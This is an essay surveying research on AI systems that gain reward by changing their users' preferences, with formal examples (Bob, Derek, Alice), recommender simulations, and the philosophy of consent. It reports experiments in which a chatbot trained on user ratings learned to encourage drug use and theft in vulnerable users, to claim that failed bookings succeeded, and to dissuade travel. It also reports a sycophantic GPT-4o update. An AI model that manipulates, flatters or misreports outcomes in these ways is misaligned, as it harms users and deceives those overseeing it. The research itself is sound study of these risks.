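| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
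|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The first exposure gives the system a reward of −100, because Bob still judges it by his original standard. Each later exposure gives 100. Over H steps, influencing Bob yields 100H − 200 and doing nothing yields 10H. Doing nothing yields more over two steps (20 compared with 0), but influence yields more over three steps (100 compared with 30) and over any longer horizon. The system then keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist for as long as it runs.

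The payoffs for inaction come from a companion example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. In it, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at first but is glad of it once she is energised. Many people would welcome that influence but object to what happens to Bob, so the system's incentive to change a user does not by itself show that the change is bad.

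Giving the first exposure a penalty far larger than 100, to reflect how much Bob might loathe the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, would only postpone the result. With a penalty of 1,000, influencing him would still give the higher total from the thirteenth step. Bob could prevent this by letting his dislike grow with the length of the horizon, but Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in turn, and the escalation would never end.

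### How far ahead the system looks

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty recommendations to give someone a taste for ambient music, a system that adds up rewards over ten cannot complete the process during training, so it cannot learn that doing so increases its reward.

A longer horizon also gives the reward gained by influencing a user more time to exceed the reward lost in doing so, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Take a person with two possible reward functions, who starts with one and can never return to it once the AI has moved her to the other. Suppose that each action has only one possible outcome, that the number of possible situations is finite, and that some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the switch than any policy can earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough,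 every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the switch, because the reward lost in switching is fixed while the advantage accumulates at every step afterwards. Bob does not quite fit the theorem, because he recovers when the system stops, but the gain outgrows the initial loss in the same way. The theorem doesn't give the required length of the horizon, and it concerns the best policy, which a given training method may never find.

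Keeping a system short-sighted does not always prevent it from influencing users, because some influence increases reward immediately and reduces it only later. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a recommender can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so she responds less to them afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead shows a trusting user clickbait, while one that looks further ahead shows her news. However, if training treats the session as ending at a fixed point, even the system that looks further ahead shows clickbait at the last step, because no later reward is counted. The user's disillusionment is mainly a change in her beliefs about the recommender, but the same reasoning applies to any influence that reduces reward only after a delay.

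Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues point out that longer horizons could also make slower strategies rewarding, such as building a compulsive habit. There may also be no single threshold between safe and unsafe horizons. In another of their examples, influencing the person gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time, while leaving the person alone gives 1 per step. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. A designer who wanted to set a safe horizon would have to know how each kind of influence affects reward over time.

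### Early demonstrations in simulation

Researchers have built small artificial worlds to test whether learning algorithms would find ways to gain by changing their users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Here, the shift can come from changing what each user likes, which is a preference change, or from driving away users who are hard to predict, which is not.

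Krueger and colleagues devised two simple tests to find out when an algorithm would exploit such a shift. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current round and takes a full point off the next. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, which the researchers had meant to prevent.

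Ordinary learning algorithms passed the test. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a system side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each agent still learned only from the current round, but the selection favoured agents that had changed their surroundings in ways that improved their own later results. A proposed remedy, "context swapping", rotates the agents through different copies of the environment, so that when one agent changes its surroundings, the next agent gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in both tests.

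It did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users whose interests matched what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues stress that the simulation's rules caused the drift. Their finding is that changing the training method increased it, without changing how success was measured. The increase appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, which suggests that the problem grows with a system's ability.

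Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that looks further ahead. It made thirty recommendations to each of five users, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. The users ranged from "strong left" to "strong right", and each had a starting probability of clicking on each source. For the strong-left user, this was 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. Research had found that exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more partisan, so Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule that an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on her own side's articles later, up to a probability of 0.75.

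Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist, whom it could not polarise, centrist articles. The same pattern appeared with users who were not in its training. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering", and say a recommender exploits it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

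The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will find this strategy where it exists. It cannot show whether real people react as the simulated users did, because the researchers programmed that reaction. The strategy did only about as well as a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The strong-left user favoured the left-wing source from the start, so the recommender strengthened her preference without changing how she ranked the sources.

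### Language models and users' ratings

Chatbots, unlike recommenders, can flatter, reassure and lie. Developers have usually trained them on the judgements of paid raters, but a thumbs-up from a user is free to collect and reflects what that user likes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model towards those with the best ratings and away from those with the worst.

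Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In a therapy-style chat, simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or steal and rewarded support, and the model learned to encourage them. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions. In a booking task, the reservation software always failed and users gave poor ratings if the model told them so, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

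In a more realistic version of the therapy task, only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The descriptions initially implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint. The harm would barely show in an average over all users. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, showed no difference between this model and the original.

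Safeguards helped less than Williams and colleagues had expected. Adding conventional safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot went from lying about reservations to talking people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This removes the wish that the system cannot satisfy, so of all the behaviour in these experiments, it comes closest to changing preferences for the sake of a better score.

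A sycophantic model that agrees with a user's politics earns its reward by matching opinions she already holds, and it would earn just as much if they never changed. Sycophancy therefore shows that training finds ways to win approval, but it is weaker evidence that training finds ways to change what people want. In practice, winning approval can also involve changing the user. Agreement may harden her opinions, and because she rates an answer after reading it, one that flatters or persuades her has already affected her when she gives the rating.

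Williams and colleagues regard it as unclear how much of the sycophancy in real chatbots comes from this kind of training and how much comes from learning from human writing, in which people often agree with each other. In their political task, the original model was already highly sycophantic, and training on ratings made it more so. Their users were simulated, but the Stanford and Anthropic findings on what real users approve of are consistent with this result.

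In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too eager to please. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the part of the training that limited sycophancy.

### Whether real systems are too short-sighted for this to matter

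The Bob example and the Q-learning recommender both depend on a system that gives up reward now for more reward later. Many deployed systems don't obviously do that. A recommender may only predict the next click, and a developer may train a chatbot on ratings of single answers. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training was so unstable that the model became no more harmful than with one or two. Companies also employ safety teams, filter their data and have a commercial reason not to disgust their customers.

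But Williams and colleagues obtained all their harmful behaviour with horizons of one or two steps, and clickbait needs only one. Short-sightedness is also harder to guarantee than it seems. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, even without selection among agents. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher, and it attributed the benefit of the previous move to the current one. A company can also introduce selection. If its engineers train several recommenders to maximise immediate clicks and then keep the one with the most users after three months, they are selecting for long-term effects that none of the recommenders was trained to produce.

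Some commercial systems are designed to optimize for more than immediate results. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook has built reinforcement learning into its platform, and Carroll and colleagues cite a short-video service that used it to keep users coming back. Chatbots may also be designed this way as methods for training over long conversations improve.

The objection is strongest against Russell's original claim that social media algorithms already change people's politics in order to predict them better. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether any recommender in use has learned a harmful long-term strategy. The simulations cannot answer that question, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would react. Real people's reactions are noisier and slower than those of five simulated users over thirty recommendations. If tampering adds as little reward in practice as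 it did in the simulations, training might never pick up the advantage. The objection is much weaker for chatbots that learn from ratings, because a single persuasive or flattering answer can be rewarded at once.

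## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now. If it places the order, it ignores a safeguard she set up for this situation. Carroll and colleagues use the case to introduce their comparison of training objectives. Even if the assistant knew exactly what Alice wanted then and what she wants now, it could still not know which preference to act on.

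The problem gets worse when the assistant can influence Alice. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up regularly eating fast food without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. The Alice who made the original request might be horrified and call this manipulation, but a developer who asked only the later Alice would conclude that the assistant works well.

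### When a person's possible selves disagree

The best policy under a person's current reward function can be a poor one under the reward function she has next year. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reachable reward function, meaning every one that the person has some chance of acquiring under at least one policy. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his present self and the conspiracy theorist he could become want opposite things.

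Preferences can change without creating this problem. If the jazz listener would want the streaming service to play whatever she asked for, whether she loved jazz or ambient music at the time, one policy suits both of her possible selves. When the selves disagree about the policy, the designer has to decide whose scores count at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

In the table below, R_θ(t) is the score the person would give step t if she were in cognitive state θ. Her state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end, and the sums run over all steps. Several objectives fail in the case of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike living as one.

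| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it appeals | A case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(t): the person scores each step as she is at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Bob: converting him pays over three steps or more |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ_H(t): the person as she ends up scores every step | People refine their judgements over time | Bob: converting him pays even over one step |
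| Initial reward | Σ R_θ₀(t): the person as she starts out scores every step | A system that ignores later preferences should gain nothing by changing them | Derek: it makes him a poet and keeps him unhappy |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ of the average R_θ(t), weighting each θ by its probability at step t without the AI | It allows for growth that would have happened anyway | Derek: left alone, he would keep his ambition, so the result is the same |
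| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(t), using only policies that leave the development of θ as it would be without the AI | It rules out influence altogether | A therapy chatbot: it may not help anyone to change |
| Myopic reward | R_θₜ(t) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to alter it | Clickbait, which pays at once |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_θ\*(t), where the designer chooses θ\* | If one set of preferences is the right one, the AI should serve it | Derek: serving his ambition changes him into someone who lacks it |
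| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No sum: the system picks a policy that every possible self scores at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one self without a loss to another | No possible self loses by its own scoring | Bob: only inaction qualifies |

Developers who have never considered the question still end up with something close to one of these objectives. If they learn a user's preferences first and then train a system to satisfy them over long conversations, they are roughly maximising initial reward. The usual way of training chatbots on raters' comparisons resembles maximising final reward if each fragment of text counts as a step, because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it. If each complete answer counts as a step, the same training resembles maximising myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues warn that these matches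 depend on strong simplifications. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the field as still working with static targets, either a fixed set of values or the preferences an assistant currently infers for its user.

### Higher scores and hindsight

Real-time reward can also favour influence that a person opposes in every state she could be in. Carroll and colleagues construct a case with two states, here called reserved and generous. In the reserved state, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence puts her in the generous state, where she scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states. But over three steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore earns more by moving her to the state in which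 she gives higher scores. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point has the same value in both states, which many philosophers and economists doubt.

Final reward gives even more scope for influence, since it counts only the person's final preferences. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist in a single step scores 100 by the preferences he ends up with, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. His earlier objection isn't counted. Alice's assistant has the same incentive if only her final satisfaction counts.

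Myopic reward, which counts only immediate results, is an inadequate solution because it can still favor clickbait. A company can also be wrong about whether its system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. Such a system picks one video at a time and does no planning. However, Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining the system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Real services depart from these conditions, and nobody has yet measured how much that weakens the effect.

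### Derek the poet

Initial reward scores everything by a person's preferences today. Carroll and colleagues show that we can't conclude it is the safest choice just because it gives a system no credit for changing those preferences. They use the case of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes the life. An assistant that maximises initial reward judges every step by the preferences Derek had at the start. He preferred to be a poet, so the best policy under this objective is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as the assistant runs. The assistant gains nothing from changing his preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he originally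 wanted.

Derek now has to write the poems, and he scores each step at −10. The assistant would behave the same way if he scored it at −10,000, because his current scores are not part of the sum. Serving a person's initial preferences can therefore leave them arbitrarily miserable by their later ones.

A second example has the same structure but shows more clearly how the AI influences the person. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. The AI can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. If it persuades him that he needs three units, he drinks two, which is what he originally wanted, and the outcome scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences. But Charlie now wants three units and worries about falling short, so by his new preferences the same outcome scores −5. Carroll and colleagues admit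 that the example is a little implausible, though a fitness app that sets its users alarming targets would do something similar.

Derek's case is less clear-cut than Charlie's. He wanted to be a poet even at the expense of his happiness, and a friend who took that seriously might also encourage him. Carroll and colleagues consider the result undesirable, but they describe such verdicts as their own normative judgements, which readers may reject. Even a reader who sides with the ambitious Derek has to accept that optimizing for initial reward does not prevent an AI from changing people.

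Final reward gives an odder result for Derek. The best policy encourages him at every step except the last, so the ambitious Derek makes the final judgement, and he approves of all the time he spent unhappily writing poetry.

### Lock-in

Initial reward can also cause lock-in, which means preventing preference changes that would otherwise have happened. Suppose a company learns what a therapy chatbot's user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then trains the chatbot to satisfy those wishes over many conversations. The chatbot will encourage the unhealthy patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Writers on the long-term future use a similar term, value lock-in, for whole societies, whereas Carroll and colleagues are concerned with one person's use of one system.

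Bob's case shows how lock-in could resist correction. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he recovers and asks it to stop, the best policy is still to convert him back. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because he will keep asking for conspiracy content as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

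Carroll and colleagues also imagine a game in which a person and a robot make soup together. Every dish needs three onions and one plate. The person cares about the team's score but also enjoys some tasks more than others, and doing a task makes her enjoy it more. At the start, she enjoys delivering plates but not handling onions.

A robot that maximises real-time reward would block her way to the plates until she gave up and carried onions instead. She would come to like carrying onions, and since each dish needs three, she would have more to enjoy. A robot that maximises initial reward would block her from the onions, even if she was passing them anyway and wanted to drop one in a pot on her way back, which would take her almost no effort and help the team. That single onion would move her tastes halfway towards onions, and she might then deliver fewer plates. Both robots would obstruct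 her while maximising the reward their designers chose.

### A policy that no possible self rejects

The last objective in the table avoids choosing among a person's selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable reward function gives it an expected total at least as high as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the total score that the person in state θ would expect to give policy π, and π_noop is the inaction policy. Inaction always passes this test because its score equals itself. Carroll and colleagues therefore add Pareto efficiency, which excludes a policy if another one that passes is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. Each self compares policies only on its own scale, so nobody has to weigh one self's scores against another's.

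The objective does permit action when the selves agree on enough. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, Taylor would prefer teaching, but every possible Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome. An AI may therefore encourage either career, but it must not do nothing. The objective does not determine which career the AI should encourage. Carroll and colleagues suggest that rules for dividing gains fairly among people might help to choose.

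Most of their other examples have no such common ground. The original Bob would score any exposure to conspiracy content as making things worse. The test also stops an AI trainer from nudging Diana, who is tired, to exercise, even though she would be glad of it afterwards. In both cases, only inaction passes. If a system can take no action that all of a user's possible selves would accept, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build it.

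The protection is also weaker than it sounds. In Charlie's case, the objective selects the policy that makes him anxious enough to drink two units of water. Every possible Charlie scores two units at least as high as the single unit he would drink without the AI, so no self objects. Yet he ends up more anxious and less satisfied, scoring his two units at −5 when he had scored the single unit at −1. Each self compares only the outcomes, on its own scale, so the comparisons leave out whether it is better to be the Charlie who wants two units or the one who worries about three.

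### How much the examples can show

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be practical. They suspect there may be no definitive account of what is best for someone whose preferences change, but they are fairly hopeful in practice because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

The conclusion rests on examples with two or three possible selves and payoffs that the researchers chose. One counterexample shows that an objective is not safe in general, but not how often it would fail. The failures can also depend on the chosen payoffs. If the converted Bob scored conspiracy content at 5 a step instead of 100, converting him would not be worthwhile under real-time reward over any horizon. A designer with a narrow product and good evidence about its users might find that one of the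 rejected objectives works well enough.

Three of the objectives (natural-shifts, constrained real-time and Pareto-efficient) depend on knowing what would happen if the AI did nothing. Changing what counts as doing nothing can reverse the result. In the clickbait example, if inaction meant showing clickbait instead of ordinary news, users would become disillusioned without any intervention, and the constrained real-time objective would require the recommender to disillusion them too.

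The model's most important omission is meta-preferences. A person scores what the AI does but cannot directly score a change from one reward function to another. Bob therefore cannot express an objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist, as distinct from an objection to the content, and Diana cannot express that she welcomes being talked into exercise. This makes their situations mathematically identical, so any rule based only on the mathematics must treat them alike. If the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, no objective of this kind gets both cases right.

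That result could be a fact about changing preferences or a sign that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description might separate them, and they suggest letting people score changes in their own reward functions, though they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant in practice. Even so, their argument is stronger evidence against the eight objectives than against the possibility of a good one. Another simplification strengthens their case, because a person's selves still disagree even when the AI is assumed to know every reward function the person could have and how its actions would change them.

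### Why the preference changed

People's answers also change when no AI is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as life expectancy after the transplant, number of dependent children and past drinking. Each session contained 60 such choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

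On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed more often when each patient had several points in their favour. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see which features mattered most. Some people relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. Others kept weighing many features but changed how much each one counted.

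Developers of AI that helps allocate kidneys by such judgements need to know which session's answers to use. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they really thought, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the right target depends on why the answers changed, which can't be determined from choices alone, even when they are collected repeatedly. Much of the variation may have been noise rather than preference change in the strict sense, and the participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions. But Alice's assistant faces the same difficulty, because it has a record of her two requests but not of what happened between them.

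All eight objectives ignore the reasons for a change, except in so far as they show up in someone's scores. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond to Carroll and colleagues by putting limits on the change itself. They argue that influence is unavoidable and often good, so developers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. Their system would maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints that they call meta-preferences:

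- **Inner coherence:** the system must not create too much conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as Alice's craving and her commitment to her health.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, the person must not regret the course of events too much.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences may move only so far from a baseline, in total and at each step.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system must not make her more mistaken about facts that shape her preferences.
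- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These constraints distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the eight objectives cannot do. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist presumably gives him false beliefs, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. The constraints also have to be applied together. Reflective endorsement alone would have the same weakness as final reward, because it depends on the person's judgment at the end, and Bob has no regrets once he is converted.

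The proposal is a sketch and includes no experiments. Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to measure the layers of preference or how much influence is too much, and they still need a baseline against which to measure influence. They suggest that the baseline should vary with the setting, so one might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor rather than with no tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention suits someone who needs protection from manipulation better than someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Their formula for bounded influence compares average preferences, so a system that pushed a person's politics left or right at random could appear to have had no influence.

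Kanwal and Tran overstate one criticism of Carroll and colleagues when they write that inaction always satisfies the Pareto-efficient objective, which would make that objective trivial. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but Taylor's case shows that it is not always Pareto-efficient. Kanwal and Tran also make the practical complaint that the objective would often recommend inaction, which Carroll and colleagues say themselves.

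### Standards for an assistant instead of preferences

A more radical response is to stop treating anyone's preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should instead follow the normative standards appropriate to its social role. It builds on the difficulties described in the other paper, which Carroll also co-wrote.

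Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot and under the influence of others. If someone's preferences change because she has learned something, an AI can try to serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed. But preferences also drift, or change because people deliberately take up new ways of life or adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the new preferences in these cases are no better informed than the old ones, so more information does not help an AI choose between them.

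For a system with a narrow job, the proposal is to work out what doing that job well involves. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant remains uncertain about what a person wants and does not assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also considers other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

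Derek's case becomes easier on this view. A good assistant would tell him what poets' lives are like, offer to help if he wanted to try, and stop encouraging him if he came to hate it, without needing to calculate which version of Derek was right. Alice's case remains difficult, because respect for her autonomy favours ordering the food and respect for her deeper values favours reminding her why she asked for help. A standard could still settle what the assistant does, for example by having it remind her once and then comply, or hold her to the earlier instruction for an hour. Alice could know this rule before giving the instruction, an advantage she would not get from any formula that adds up her different selves' scores.

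Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. When raters compare a chatbot's answers, they usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful the answers are, not how much they themselves would enjoy them, so their judgements are evidence about a standard. This description fits paid raters better than users who click a thumbs-up, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, because those clicks mostly record what people liked. Even if a user's wants no longer determine how an assistant should help her, it still has to learn what they are, so it can still misread or influence her.

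*Positive Alignment* (2026), a survey of attempts to make AI support human flourishing, takes the idea further. It accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override a person's preferences for the sake of her relationships or the institutions she depends on. Who sets those standards then matters more. Overriding Alice's order is just as paternalistic when the assistant's role requires it as when its designers favored her earlier self.

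Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, and they expect different systems to follow different ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, also rejects preferences as the target, but objects that a fair negotiation can endorse bad values if the parties hold them. It proposes objective minimum requirements that every agreement must meet, and accepts that these would rule out many preferences people actually have. But somebody would have to choose the requirements, and people disagree about those too. The same objection applies to privileged reward, where the designer has to choose which preferences are the right ones.

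## Does the person's own approval make a change legitimate?

On one view, a person's approval makes a change in their preferences legitimate, meaning that the change meets the moral standards for preference changes. If Diana is glad that her AI trainer talked her into exercising, it seems presumptuous for a designer to object. But Diana disliked the nudge when it came, so proponents of this view have to specify when she must approve and in what frame of mind.

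There are four main versions. Suppose an AI system moves a person from old preferences to new ones.

- **Advance approval:** the change is legitimate if she approves of it before it begins, while she still has the old preferences.
- **Later approval:** the change is legitimate if she approves of it once she has the new preferences.
- **Higher-order approval:** the change is legitimate if it gives her preferences that she wants to have, or wants to act on.
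- **Idealised approval:** the change is legitimate if a better informed and more reflective version of her would approve of it.

Approval before a change resembles the initial-reward objective, and approval afterward resembles the final-reward objective, except that the person judges the change itself as well as what the AI does.

### Approval beforehand

Advance approval would protect Bob, who would refuse to become a conspiracy theorist. It would also let Diana authorise her trainer's nudges on a day when she has some energy. Advance approval works less well when people cannot know what they are agreeing to.

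The philosopher L. A. Paul opens her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*. In her example, you have one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they say that no human can understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm does not settle whether you should become one, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

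The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls an experience transformative if it both teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and changes her core preferences. Having a first child can do both, while tasting durian only teaches her what the fruit tastes like. L. A. Paul imagines someone who thinks of herself as essentially child-free, although all the evidence shows that she would value parenthood far more than her present life once she had a child. To maximise her expected utility, she would have to replace her present self with one whose preferences she rejects.

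Requiring advance approval respects a woman's refusal to become a parent. But her refusal is poor evidence that parenthood would be bad for her, and always following such refusals would block any growth that people can appreciate only after it has happened.

Some philosophers reply that people can know enough in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind's argument that someone with a good imagination can extrapolate from babysitting to parenthood. Paul answers Harman that someone with enough of this experience has already been transformed. Sarah Moss adds that statistics about other people help only those who know they are not exceptions. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural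 do. A woman who might decline one does not know that she has a one-in-two chance of finding birth miraculous. If a companion app told new users how earlier users had changed, the new users would have the same difficulty.

A review of Paul's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that her own solution is to choose an experience for the sake of discovery, whether or not it turns out to be good. Someone could approve of an AI system's influence on those terms, but such open-ended approval would also cover Bob's conversion if he had signed up out of curiosity.

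Many changes also offer no obvious moment to ask for the person's approval. In the encyclopedia's account of love, no single smile, coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but decades later the couple have become people they could not have imagined. Similarly, the jazz listener could accept each ambient track without considering whether she wanted eight months of them to change her taste. *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), the Center for Humane Technology's interview with Paul, applies her puzzle to social media, where people can decide whether to use it based on the preferences they have now or those they would have as habitual users.

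Warnings do not necessarily make advance approval better informed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to treat the user's side of a personal problem as justified throughout the conversation. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Someone who agrees to use such a chatbot because she expects to discount its flattery may therefore underestimate how much it will influence her.

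### Approval afterwards

Judging a change by the person's later approval fits the way people talk about good teachers, whom they often thank for lessons they resented. This test would also allow the child-free woman's transformation. But it would allow changes to people like Bob too, who has no regrets once he judges by a conspiracy theorist's standards. Worse, a system could pass the test by changing people more thoroughly, since a half-converted Bob might still object. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) makes the general point that when a standard of evaluation changes, any verdict on the change depends on whether one uses the standard from before, during or after it.

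Experiments with AI show that people's approval can be a poor guide to how they were influenced. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people rated their options in financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI. Those who talked to manipulative agents then rated the best options lower and harmful ones higher, but they rated the agents themselves about the same as other participants rated neutral agents.

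The behaviour that influences a person can also win their approval. The Stanford study of agreeable chatbots, earlier titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that when a chatbot's agreement made people surer of themselves, it also won their trust. A friendly tone alone did not change how people judged their own conduct, but it slightly changed how they saw the chatbot, so approval can rise for reasons unrelated to any change in the user.

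People may disapprove too little because they do not notice the influence. *First Impressions* (2026) studied AI summaries shown alongside user reviews. The summaries influenced participants more than the reviews did about twice as often as participants reported, and they influenced even people who had marked them as unhelpful. People who do notice the influence may still not disapprove of it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that used details of a person's situation changed people's decisions. Participants reported feeling more influenced but thought no worse of the AI, and they did not become more confident in its recommendation.

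Most of these results concern beliefs and decisions, and people might object more to a lasting change of preference. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them mostly went on believing them, whereas those who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted presumably still had the values that the messages went against. This suggests that regret is good evidence that something went wrong, but its absence is weak evidence that nothing did, because the influence may have removed the person's grounds for objecting.

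### Approval by higher-order preferences

Higher-order approval depends on which of their preferences a person uses to judge the others, regardless of when they judge. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) observes that people can step back from their own minds and "approve of what we notice ourselves feeling", or disapprove of it. He based a theory of free will on this ability in a 1971 article.

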